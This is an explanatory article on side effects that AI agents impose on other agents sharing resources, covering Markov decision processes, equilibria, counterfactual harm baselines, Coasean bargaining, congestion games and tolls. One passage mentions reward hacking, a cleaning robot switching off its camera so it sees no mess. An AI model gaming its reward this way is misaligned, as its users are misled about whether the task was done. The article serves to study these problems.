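# Side effects that AI agents impose on other agents in a shared environment

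## Agents, side effects and shared environments

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective, usually for a person or organisation, its user. Many agents now share environments such as markets, road networks, codebases and online services. One agent can use up or slow down something that another needs, leaving the other agent's user worse off. AI researchers call such a consequence a side effect when the first agent's objective doesn't account for it. Economists use an older term, externality, for a harm or benefit to someone other than the party whose choice produced it.

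Suppose Ana and Ben work for a travel firm that pays for 600 calls a day to an online database of hotel prices, where a call is one request from a program. Each asks an agent for the current prices of 300 hotels, Ana in Lisbon and Ben in Prague. Ana's agent starts at eight. Prices change during the morning, so it looks up every hotel twice, and by nine it has used all 600 calls. When Ben's agent starts at ten, the database returns an error for every call, and it keeps doing so until midnight, so Ben gets no prices that day. Ana's agent broke no rule and did its task well, and that task had nothing to do with Ben.

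The hotel case is invented, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built a similar test environment in *Worse Together*. Between 4 and 16 researchers each give an agent a queue of jobs, and all the agents draw on one overnight budget of tokens, the units of text companies use to meter language model use. The budget is too small for all the jobs, so some have to wait. Each researcher describes only the deadlines of their own jobs and what happens if those jobs are late, so no researcher's request determines whose jobs wait.

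### One agent and its objective

The usual mathematical model of an agent at work is the Markov decision process. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. A state describes the situation at one moment; for Ana's agent it lists the hotels already priced and the calls left. An action is something the agent can do next, such as looking up a hotel or stopping. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and "Markov" means that this probability does not depend on anything that happened before s. The reward r(s, a, s′) is a number that scores each step, such as one point for each hotel priced. A policy π is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The value of a state under π is the total reward the agent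 can expect from then on, V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy makes this value as high as possible in every state.

People give commercial assistants instructions in ordinary words and never write down a reward function. The model is still useful because it shows where the calculation could account for Ben but does not. The state includes the number of calls left, since Ana's agent needs calls, but no term of r depends on how many calls Ben's agent will find. Two policies that price all of Ana's hotels earn the same 300 points, even if one leaves 300 calls for Ben and the other leaves none.

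AI researchers first studied this gap with a single agent in mind. The standard reference, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), lists side effects among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. In its example, a designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is the quickest.

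Subtracting reward for breaking the vase would protect the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer cannot list every such disruption in advance. More generally, Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective about one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". An agent that optimises such an objective will accept a large disruption elsewhere in return for a tiny gain on its task. They also argued that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because people have often already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a change that nobody chose is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

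Side effects differ from reward hacking, another problem on the same list. A cleaning robot hacks its reward if it switches off its camera and so sees no mess to clean, while the office stays dirty. An agent that causes a side effect still does its job, as when the box arrives or Ana gets her prices.

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) observe that designers have the most trouble spotting side effects that do not stop an agent from finishing its task. Their everyday example is a self-driving car that obeys the traffic rules, yields to pedestrians, and drives through puddles at full speed. This minimises travel time but splashes people on the pavement, which the car's model of the world does not mark as undesirable. Side effects can also occur when the objective is well chosen. Self-driving cars in Boston,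 programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not move. The cars' users wanted them to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds away. Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that many side effects are too serious to ignore but not serious enough to justify withdrawing the product.

Most early work on remedies considered a single robot acting alone, and much of it proposed impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward when it changes its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues took a broader view, writing that avoiding side effects is a proxy for the more basic aim of avoiding negative externalities, and that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided. On this view, a side effect should be measured by how it affects somebody's interests, and the amount of change in the environment is only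 a clue to that. Defining this effect precisely when it falls on another agent's user takes some care, because the definition must specify what would have happened otherwise.

### When the other agents choose too

Unlike a vase, which stays where it is, Ben's agent has its own policy, and that policy may change in response to what Ana's agent does.

Models can include other agents without taking that last step. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a workshop in which an agent takes a tool from the shed and carries it about for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it, while others wait. They give the agent a share of the reward that the others receive, so that returning the tool becomes worth the walk. To keep the mathematics tractable they assume that every other agent follows a fixed policy. Under that assumption the others are, in effect, part of the weather. If Ben's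 agent picks action b in state s with probability π_B(b | s), then Ana's agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the transition function

T_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

The sum averages over everything Ben's agent might do. Now suppose that Ben, annoyed at having no prices, tells his agent to start at seven. π_B changes, and so T_A changes too, although nobody has changed Ana's agent or the database. The policy that was best for Ana yesterday may be a poor one today. If her agent adapts, the problem that Ben's agent has to solve also changes. The best policy for each agent therefore depends on what the other is doing.

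Game theory is the study of choices that depend on one another in this way. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. A social optimum is the set of choices with the best total outcome for all agents. Self-interested agents can settle at an equilibrium, but it need not be a social optimum.

The hotel case is simple enough to work out in full. Let both agents start at eight, and let each choose between looking up every hotel once and looking up every hotel twice in quick succession. A price that the agent has looked up once is worth 1 point to its user. A price it has looked up twice is more reliable and worth 1.6 points. An agent that makes double look-ups sends calls twice as fast. The 600 calls then divide as follows:

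- If both agents look up once, each spends 300 calls and prices all 300 hotels, for 300 points each.
- If Ana's agent looks up twice and Ben's once, Ana's takes 400 calls before the allowance runs out and prices 200 hotels, for 320 points. Ben's agent gets 200 calls and 200 points. With the roles exchanged, so are the scores.
- If both look up twice, each gets 300 calls and prices 150 hotels, for 240 points.

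In the table, the first number in each cell is Ana's score and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben's agent looks up once | Ben's agent looks up twice |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent looks up once** | 300, 300 | 200, 320 |
| **Ana's agent looks up twice** | 320, 200 | 240, 240 |

If Ben's agent looks up once, Ana's agent scores 320 by looking up twice and 300 by looking up once. If Ben's agent looks up twice, Ana's scores 240 by looking up twice and 200 by looking up once. Looking up twice is better for Ana in both cases, and by symmetry it is better for Ben. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the bottom-right cell, with a total of 480 points, while the social optimum is the top-left cell, with a total of 600. Each user ends up 60 points worse off than if both agents had looked up once, and neither can fix this alone, because an agent that switched to single look-ups while the other did not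 would fall from 240 to 200.

The agents use all 600 calls in every cell, so the loss comes from how they use the calls, not from idle capacity. A second look-up of the same hotel adds 0.6 points for the agent that makes it, but using that call on a hotel that neither agent had priced would have added a full point for one of the users. When Ana's agent moves from the top-left cell to the one below, Ana gains 20 points and Ben loses 100. Ben's loss is an externality, and it is also a side effect because Ana's objective leaves it out. A single agent that maximised the two users' total would stay in the top-left cell, because moving would lower that total by 80 points.

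In this example, whether the equilibrium falls short of the social optimum depends on the worth of a double-checked price, which the table sets at 1.6. Below 4/3, looking up once is each agent's best choice whatever the other does, and the agents reach the optimum. Between 4/3 and 1.5, both the top-left and the bottom-right cells are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each agent expects the other to do. From 1.5 to 2, both agents look up twice, and their total falls short of the optimum. Above 2, the bottom-right cell also has the highest total. The presence of several self-interested agents is therefore little guide to whether they will harm each other on balance, which depends on the payoffs.

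The table makes two simplifications that matter for real systems. First, it covers a single day. Agents that meet every morning can make today's restraint depend on yesterday's, which may sustain single look-ups as an equilibrium. Second, it assumes that both agents start together. In the opening case, Ana's agent had a two-hour lead and collected 480 points to Ben's zero. That total is the same as in the bottom-right cell, but all of it went to one user. The total doesn't measure how points are divided, so a social optimum in the sense used here need not be fair.

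### Personal and coding agents in 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, few people had an agent that could act for them on the open internet. Meta opened its personal agent, Muse, to the public on 8 September. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. A quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, used it daily. Muse browses the web, sends email and books travel, and people use it most often for shopping. Different users' agents therefore deal with the same shops, seats and booking pages. Meta is also working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a standard for dealings between customers' agents and businesses' agents, so in time both the customer and the business may be using an agent.

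OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, also appeared in September, at first only for subscribers to its Pro plan. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the heavy computing cost as one reason for the narrow launch. OpenAI extended Dots to its Plus plan on 2 December. According to the company's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they are now available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and Business plans and come as a default in the Enterprise version. Dots can sign in to websites with a user's saved passwords (Ortiz, 2026), so they can reach services that the user has ordinary accounts with.

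On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, programmers and coding agents propose changes to a codebase through pull requests, which a reviewer can accept or reject. In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests, about six times the number in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same six months. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) describes the figure as a minimum because GitHub can count only the agents it detects. The figure measures proposals, not finished software, but proposals are the relevant measure for shared environments because each one takes up a reviewer's time and a place in the queue whether or not anyone accepts it.

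## What counts as a side effect on another agent

Ben got no hotel prices because Ana's agent had used up the day's calls. How much this harmed Ben depends on how many prices he would have got otherwise, which depends on what Ana's agent would have done instead.

### A working definition

Let i be the agent whose conduct is in question and j the agent that feels the consequences. G_j is j's outcome, π_i is the policy that i actually follows, π_i⁰ is a baseline policy that i might have followed instead, and π_others stands for the policies of everyone else, j included. The effect of i on j is

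Δ(i→j) = E[G_j | π_i, π_others] − E[G_j | π_i⁰, π_others].

A negative number means i left j worse off than the baseline would have. The effect is a side effect if i's objective gives the same score to any two courses of events that differ only in how j fares. Side effects can also benefit j.

G_j should measure how well j's user does. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) separates AI systems that might have welfare of their own from delegates, which choose on behalf of a person. It attributes a delegate's resource use to that person and leaves the delegate out of welfare comparisons. Shopping and coding agents fit this description, so we can define side effects on them without claiming that AI agents can suffer or prosper. If Ben's agent receives errors all day, Ben is the one who doesn't get the prices. Perrier also defines a gap between what a delegate's objective rewards and what is good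 for its user. This gap matters for measurement because an agent rewarded for every call it attempted could score highly while Ben got nothing.

Because Δ is an average, it can hide harm. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but half of the people the second treatment kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. They define harm by counting only the cases in which a person would have done better under the default action, and benefit by counting only those in which the person would have done worse. They prove that the change in expected utility, which is what Δ measures, equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An agent that slightly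 speeds up Ben's work on nine days and loses him an important booking on the tenth may therefore have a Δ near zero.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose Ben's agent, like Ana's, looks up every hotel twice, and each double-checked price is again worth 1.6 points. With 600 calls it would score 480 points, and with 300 calls it would price 150 hotels and score 240. On the actual day it starts at ten and scores nothing. The effect of Ana's agent depends on the baseline as follows.

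| Baseline for Ana's agent | Calls left at ten | Ben's score in the baseline | Effect on Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction: the agent makes no calls | 600 | 480 | −480 |
| Absence: Ana does not work at the firm, which buys 300 calls per employee | 300 | 240 | −240 |
| Typical agent: it does what most agents at the firm do, which is to look up every price twice from eight o'clock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers measure different things. Comparison with inaction shows everything that Ana's agent took out of Ben's reach. Comparison with Ana's absence shows whether Ben would be better off without her as a colleague, which matters if her presence also brings in resources. Comparison with a typical agent shows whether hers behaved worse than people there expect, but it has a serious weakness, because it rates every agent as harmless when they all follow the same wasteful custom.

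Inaction can do damage, so it isn't always a neutral baseline. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box does not become passive by suddenly stopping. They suggest an alternative baseline, a policy already known to be safe, even if it does the task less well. The same problem arises when a coding agent locks a shared file and then goes idle, since the lock can block other agents. In medicine, Richens and colleagues would compare a drug with a placebo but a negligent decision with standard clinical practice. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) likewise treats the default as an input that the modeller supplies, along with the utility function. This seems right, because no fact about the database determines which row of the table is correct. Anyone who reports a side effect therefore has to report the baseline with it.

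Some definitions compare an action with a baseline but don't require that anyone be worse off. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls an action "side-effect-bearing" if, compared with a null action, it changes designated outside systems such as ledgers or databases in a way the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse. Payments, emails and code deployments all qualify, even when the user asked for them. This definition suits an insurer deciding which actions to price, but it can't be used to tell whether another agent has lost anything.

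### Whether the others adapt

The formula holds everyone else's policy fixed. Suppose instead that Ben learns about Ana's habits and has his agent start at seven. It uses all 600 calls before eight. Because the prices are three hours older when Ben needs them, each is worth a tenth less to him, and he scores 432. If Ana's agent had done nothing, Ben would have had no reason to start early and would have scored 480. When Ben can adapt, the effect on him shrinks from −480 to −48, but Ana now gets no prices.

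*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) gives a way to split the −48 into parts. Its method isolates the part of an action's effect that comes through chosen agents' responses, using a hypothetical case in which the action never happened but those agents respond as if it had. Here, that means Ana's agent makes no calls, but Ben's still starts at seven. Ben again scores 432, so his entire remaining loss comes from his own precaution. Neither figure is more correct than the other, because the fixed-policy figure describes the first morning, before anyone has reacted, and the adaptive figure describes what Ben can expect once he has reacted.

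In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) measured adaptive effects in a simulated market where language models ran eight competing companies for 500 simulated days. To measure a model's effect on a rival, they reran the market with a fixed, rule-based policy in that model's place, let the other companies respond afresh, and calculated the difference between the rival's two results. Compared with the rule-based policy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $132,000 more for its company, while its seven rivals together were about $221,000 worse off. GPT-6 Astra earned about $116,000 more, and its rivals together gained about $350,000.

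Yan and colleagues also tried a baseline company that kept its opening settings and made no further decisions. For seven of the eight models, the change in the market's total kept the same sign. The evidence about which model hurt which was much weaker. Of the 56 ordered pairs of models, only four showed an average effect larger than its standard deviation across five runs. When every agent adapts, a single run is poor evidence that one particular agent harmed another.

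### Where agents can affect one another by accident

Some environments rule out such effects. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguished these environments, task oriented domains, from others. In these domains, each agent has its own list of tasks, shared resources are unlimited, and an agent that works through its list neither helps nor hinders anyone else. For example, one postman delivers another's letter only if the other hands it over.

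In a state-oriented domain, a goal is a set of states of the world, any of which would satisfy the agent, and a step towards one agent's goal may undo or fulfil another's. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example is a couple who share a car. Taking the car to work would be a good plan for either of them alone, but if one takes it, the other can't. At the weekend, the wife drives to a baseball game, which happens to clear the garage where her husband wants to do carpentry.

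Coordination in a task-oriented domain never leaves an agent worse off than acting alone, because at worst each agent does its own tasks. A couple sharing a car has no such guarantee, since a husband who drops his wife at her office first has a longer trip than if he drove alone.

The two domains differ in their environment. If the hotel database sold unlimited calls, Ana and Ben would be in a task oriented domain with the same agents and instructions, so a larger allowance could remove the problem without changing either agent. Few shared services strictly meet the condition, though, because enough requests will slow down any server.

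### Harm with two causes

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that the problem of harm is reciprocal, because preventing i from harming j harms i. He wanted people to ask which harm is more serious. Describing a side effect as i's effect on j instead suggests that i is the one to restrain, perhaps with a tax equal to the damage, such as a road toll.

In one of Coase's cases, the owners of a house rebuilt it in 1876 with a much higher wall and stacked timber on the roof, after which their neighbour's chimneys smoked whenever he lit a fire. A jury awarded the neighbour £40, but the appeal judges reversed the verdict, holding that he caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires. That conclusion follows only if one takes the wall as given. Coase replied that "both parties cause the damage", since removing either the wall or the fires would stop the smoke.

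Choosing a baseline means taking something as given in this way. The figure of −480 assumes that Ben was entitled to find all 600 calls available at ten. If we instead take Ana's eight o'clock run as given, Ben lost his prices because he started late. Δ measures how much Ben's outcome depends on Ana's agent, not who should have given way.

Coase also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the resource would end up in its most valuable use no matter who held the right to it. The hotel case is an example, if points stand for money. Three hundred of the calls are worth 180 points to Ana as second look-ups and 300 points to Ben as first look-ups. If calls belong to whoever starts first, Ben can buy those 300 from Ana at any price between 180 and 300. If all the calls belong to Ben, Ana can buy 300 from him in the same price range. In both cases each agent looks up every hotel once and the total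 reaches its maximum of 600, so the right to the calls affects only which agent pays the other.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) extends this kind of bargaining to a setting where one party controls the environment, another pays it to act differently, and both are learning. It proves that payments can recover the best total outcome. Coase thought it very unrealistic to assume that bargaining is free, because people must find the other party, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Ana's agent would fail at the first of these steps, because it does not know that Ben exists.

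### Sabotage, competition and prices

If Ana had told her agent to keep Ben from getting prices, Δ would still be −480, but Ben's failure would be the objective, not a side effect. Harm that serves as a means is harder to classify. Reservation systems sometimes make phantom bookings, which hold places that nobody may use. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives these as an example of how competing AIs can degrade a shared resource. If an agent holds three tables so that its user can decide later, the other diners' loss is a side effect. If the bookings help the user only because a rival finds the restaurant full, the rival's loss is a means, even if the objective mentions only the user's gain. A rough test is whether the agent would still act if doing so didn't harm the other party.

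Competition also harms rivals unintentionally. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou described cases where A serves B for payment and incidentally harms others who cannot enforce compensation, as when one landowner's game preserve fills a neighbour's fields with rabbits. He excluded competitors, or "producers of like services", from this class. He also explained that a better production method imposes no social cost by lowering prices, because buyers gain what the older producers lose. Canal companies therefore had no good claim against the railways for losses caused by lower prices.

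Suppose an agent helps a shop cut the price of an item from $10 to $8, and an older shop matches the cut on the 100 items it sells. The older shop loses $200 and its customers save $200. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect that works through prices and only moves money from one party to another, except when a price fall forces sales and so causes real losses. By the working definition, the agent has had a side effect of −$200 on the older shop. Whether society has lost anything also depends on the effect on customers.

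Pecuniary effects can also be beneficial. According to work by Dai and Koh cited in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), purchasing agents that depart from their users' preferences can lower market prices, which helps other buyers.

Research on AI agents does not always distinguish the two kinds of loss. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list both a rival vendor's revenue and the risk to workers' safety among the things a purchasing agent's order can affect. The revenue one vendor loses may go to another, whereas nobody gains from a worker's injury. Similarly, the market total that Yan and colleagues report includes the companies' cash and stock but not their customers. Some of the money Sol's rivals lost may have gone to simulated shoppers through lower prices.

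### Hard cases

An agent that outbids another can leave the loser worse off. Suppose the last room in a hotel is worth $120 to Ana and $100 to Ben, and the hotel would accept $60. Ana's agent wins the auction at $100. If it had stayed out, Ben would have paid $60 and come out $40 ahead, so its effect on him is −$40. The hotel gains that $40, Ana gains $20, and the room goes to the person who values it more. This is a pecuniary externality, and it is worth tolerating if Ana's higher bid reflects a greater need for the room and not just a larger bank balance. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) favours markets for dividing resources among agents because no single coordinator could process everybody's preferences, but it also asks whether agents should do more to make the division fair.

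Booking the last appointment at a clinic involves no price. Suppose the slot is worth 40 to Ana and 100 to Ben, and her agent books it a minute before his would have. Ben loses 100 and Ana gains 40, so the total falls by 60, which nobody else receives. But if a third patient's agent was ahead of Ben's in the queue, that patient would have had the slot if Ana's agent had held back. In that case the effect on Ben is zero, and the third patient bears the loss.

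An effect can be negligible between any two agents but large when added up across ten thousand of them. Suppose each agent delays every other agent by a tenth of a millisecond. Nobody would notice one such delay, but each agent's user waits about a second in total, and each agent imposes about a second of total delay on the others. Pigou's example of this pattern was motor cars wearing out the roads.

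A threshold creates a worse problem. Suppose a service fails when more than 9,000 requests arrive at once, and each of 10,000 agents sends one. If any one agent is removed, 9,999 requests still arrive, so the service still fails and Δ is zero for every agent. The failure is a joint side effect, a harm that none of the agents would have produced alone. Measuring it requires changing the policies of a whole group in the formula, for instance by having 1,000 agents wait. Dividing the harm among the agents is a further problem.

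Finally, the goal that an agent obstructs may be a bad one. Suppose a shopping agent's traffic triggers a rate limit on a shop's checkout page, which stops another agent from testing stolen card numbers. The shopping agent has had a negative side effect on the card-testing agent, but hardly anyone would want it to take more care. (If the shop's own security agent had blocked the card testing, that would have been its objective, not a side effect.) Δ records the card-testing agent's loss, but whether that loss deserves any weight is a moral or legal judgement.

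Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues make such judgements explicit by giving every other agent its own weight in the acting agent's reward. They also show that protecting one agent can burden another. In one example, the acting agent gives a garden owner so much weight that it gives up 50 points for a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer path.

### Is avoiding side effects a good proxy?

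Amodei and colleagues claim in only a few lines that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, but other parts of the same discussion support the claim. The full argument has four premises. It is convincing for a lone robot among furniture, where breaking things is nearly the same as harming people. It is much weaker when other agents share the environment, mainly because of the fourth premise.

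1. *A side effect matters only if it affects somebody's interests.* One objection is that the interests may be those of the agent's own user. A robot that breaks its user's vase has caused a side effect but no externality, because the loss falls on the person who chose to run it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues would also have an agent consider waterways and the climate, which have no interests in the ordinary sense.

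2. *What people want to avoid, then, is negative externalities.* Pigou's railways and Coase's neighbours both count against this. An agent that avoided every negative externality could never undercut a competitor, win an auction or book the last appointment. A better target is an overall loss once everyone's gains and losses are counted, the agent's own user included. That requires a common scale, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that different agents' rewards may come on very different ones.

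3. *Unplanned changes are bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.* This is plausible for a living room. The present state of a shared service is partly the result of agents competing with one another, and nobody may have wanted it. If Ana's and Ben's agents both start at eight, a fault that disabled double look-ups would raise their total from 480 to 600.

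4. *Agents cannot yet model everyone's interests, so limiting side effects is a workable substitute.* In 2016 Amodei and colleagues judged that practical systems with rich enough models of other people were still a long way off. But a substitute is useful only if it rises and falls with the thing it replaces, and the amount of change in the environment is a poor guide to harm when the harm consists of using something up. Ana's agent broke nothing and altered no records. The only thing it changed was a counter, which went from 600 to 0.

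## Congestion, where each user slows the others

Ana's agent used up a fixed allowance and left Ben's with nothing. Many shared resources have no such cut-off but slow down as more users arrive. Each extra car on a road, or request in a server's queue, makes others wait a little longer. One user's effect on any other is usually too small to notice, but the delays add up, and congestion theory gives exact results on how large the total can get.

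### Congestion games

The standard model is the congestion game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal published in 1973. It has a set of agents and a set of resources, such as roads or servers. Each agent picks a combination of resources that does its job, such as the stretches of road that make up a route. If k agents use resource e, each incurs a cost c_e(k), which depends on how many agents use the resource but not on which ones. An agent's total cost is the sum of the costs of the resources it uses.

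Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has a Nash equilibrium in pure choices, in which each agent settles on one option and has no need to randomise. Not every game has one. In rock-paper-scissors, whatever the two players choose, at least one of them would rather have chosen something else. Rosenthal's proof relies on a single number, the potential:

Φ = Σ_e [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(n_e)],

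where n_e is the number of agents using resource e. Suppose an agent moves from e to f. The sum for e loses its last term, c_e(n_e), which is what the agent was paying. The sum for f gains the term c_f(n_f + 1), which is what the agent pays now. So Φ changes by exactly as much as the agent's own cost, and every move that helps the mover lowers Φ. There are only finitely many ways to assign agents to resources, so such moves have to stop somewhere, and where they stop no agent can gain by moving alone.

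Three agents share two servers. Each agent waits 2 seconds per agent on the first server, counting itself, or 3 seconds per agent on the second. If all three use the first server, each waits 6 seconds and Φ = 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. When one agent moves to the second server, its wait drops from 6 seconds to 3, and Φ also drops by 3, to 9. Neither of the others would gain by following, since its wait would rise from 4 seconds to 6, so the agents have reached an equilibrium.

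The move cut the total wait from 18 seconds to 11, a larger drop than in Φ, because it also saved the two remaining agents 2 seconds each. Φ omits that saving, as does the agent's own calculation. Self-interested agents therefore make moves that lower Φ, while the social optimum is the arrangement that minimizes the total wait. In this example the same arrangement minimizes both, but in general it may not.

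The proof also requires every agent to add the same load. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) describes a small network with two players, one sending twice as much traffic as the other, where at least one player wants to switch routes whichever routes they choose. AI agents send very different numbers of requests, so they are not guaranteed to reach a state where none of them wants to switch.

### Pigou's two roads

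Pigou's example is the simplest case in which the equilibrium differs from the optimum. Two roads connect the same two towns, and a very large number of drivers want to make the trip. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it.

The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so everyone uses it. Then x = 1, and every trip takes 1 hour. If only a share x used the narrow road, the average trip would take

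x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

hours. This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy, which is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the cost of the optimum, is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. With so many drivers the potential becomes x²/2 + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1, so the drivers' own moves take them past the optimum to the end of the scale.

No driver is worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium. Half of them still take an hour, and the other half take 30 minutes. But the optimum doesn't last, because anyone on the wide road can save half an hour by switching.

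Congestion does more harm when delay rises more steeply than a straight line. Roughgarden also considers a narrow road that takes x^p hours when a fraction x of drivers use it. With p = 10, everyone still uses the narrow road at equilibrium and takes an hour. A planner who moved 21% of the drivers to the wide road would cut the narrow road's time to about 5 minutes and the average to about 17, so the price of anarchy is 3.5. This ratio grows without limit as p grows. Delay on a server also rises steeply near capacity, which is why overloaded online services are a problem in their own right.

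### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can slow every driver down. In the usual illustration, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End each take T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on that road. The roads from A to End and from Start to B each take 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

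Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End needs 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so others follow. At the new equilibrium, all 4,000 drivers use the link, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, because that would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

A driver who switches from the route through A to the link still uses the road from Start to A, but adds one car to the road from B to End.

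- The first driver to switch saves 25 minutes. The extra car delays each of the 2,000 drivers between B and End by a hundredth of a minute, or 20 minutes in all, so the switch does more good than harm.
- The last driver to switch saves 5 minutes, by taking 80 instead of 85, and costs the others 40 minutes in all.

The average trip is shortest, at 64.7 minutes, when exactly 500 drivers use the link, and it gets longer as more join them. The price of anarchy is therefore 80/64.7, or about 1.24. At this optimum, the 500 drivers on the link take 45 minutes, but the other 3,500 take 67.5, which is longer than before the city built the link.

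### How large the loss can be

Roughgarden shows that if each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and every road's travel time has the form ax + b, where x is the traffic on that road, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. This holds for any network, however complex, so none does worse than Pigou's two roads. Under these conditions, all equilibria of a network also have the same total travel time, so the loss doesn't depend on which one the drivers reach.

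When there are finitely many agents and each adds the same noticeable load, the limit for the same cost functions rises to 5/2, and one network can have both good and bad equilibria. Roughgarden's example has four agents on a triangle, with a separate road in each direction between each pair of corners. Each agent can reach its destination directly or through the third corner. If all four go directly, each has a delay of 1, for a total of 4. If all four take the detour, two have a delay of 3 and two have a delay of 2, for a total of 10. No agent can then reduce its delay by switching alone, because the others' detours have filled its direct road. A few AI agents that each send heavy traffic to the same servers are more like this case than like a city of drivers.

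These bounds are worst cases, and a particular network may lose no efficiency. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) uses a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro before its North–South line opened, after it opened, and with a possible further line. In all three versions, the equilibrium was also the optimum.

Congestion games also have trouble representing traffic jams. They assume that delay rises with the number of vehicles using a road, but Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads* that on a jammed road, delay rises as the flow of vehicles falls. A jammed road can carry the same flow as a nearly empty one but with a very different delay, so a single delay function c(x) can't represent both.

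### The toll that restores the optimum

If x drivers use a road and each pays c(x), the total cost on it is x · c(x). One more driver raises this total by its derivative,

c(x) + x · c′(x).

The first term, c(x), is the delay the new driver experiences. The second, x · c′(x), is the extra delay the driver causes each of the others, multiplied by the number of others. Drivers already take the first term into account, and a toll equal to the second, calculated at the optimal traffic level, makes them take account of both. Roughgarden proves that a traffic flow is optimal exactly when it is an equilibrium for drivers who face the full cost c(x) + x · c′(x), provided that x · c(x) is a smooth convex function on every road.

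On Pigou's narrow road c(x) = x, so c′(x) = 1, and at the optimum x = 1/2 the toll is worth half an hour. A driver on the narrow road then spends 30 minutes driving and pays the toll, while a driver on the wide road spends an hour driving and pays no toll. Drivers have no reason to prefer either road, so the even split is an equilibrium.

Counting the toll as time, each driver now spends the equivalent of an hour on the trip, the same as without the toll. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, so drivers benefit only if someone returns the money or spends it on them. On Braess's network, the toll on each of the two congested roads is worth 22.5 minutes. Every route then takes the equivalent of 90 minutes, toll included, compared with 80 at the equilibrium without tolls, so drivers who get none of the revenue back would be right to oppose the toll.

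To set the toll in advance, an authority has to know how steeply delay rises with traffic on each road and how many people want to travel between each pair of places, since the optimal traffic level depends on both. It could instead charge according to current traffic and keep adjusting, which requires less knowledge but assumes that drivers respond fairly steadily. The authority also has to convert minutes of delay into money. If users value time differently, a single price may deter poorer users rather than those with less urgent trips. Lazar and colleagues add that congestion pricing can be difficult to administer and can require large changes to infrastructure. The operator of an online service is better placed than a city because it can measure its own response times at different loads and already meters each request. A difference reward, which scores an agent by the group's outcome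 with it present minus the outcome without it, has much the same effect as the toll.

### Autonomous vehicles that learn their routes

The theory so far describes the state agents end up in once none of them would gain by changing its choice. An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries actions and favours those that earned more reward, so it has to reach that state while the other agents are experimenting too. The evidence on what happens when agents learn together like this comes from simulations.

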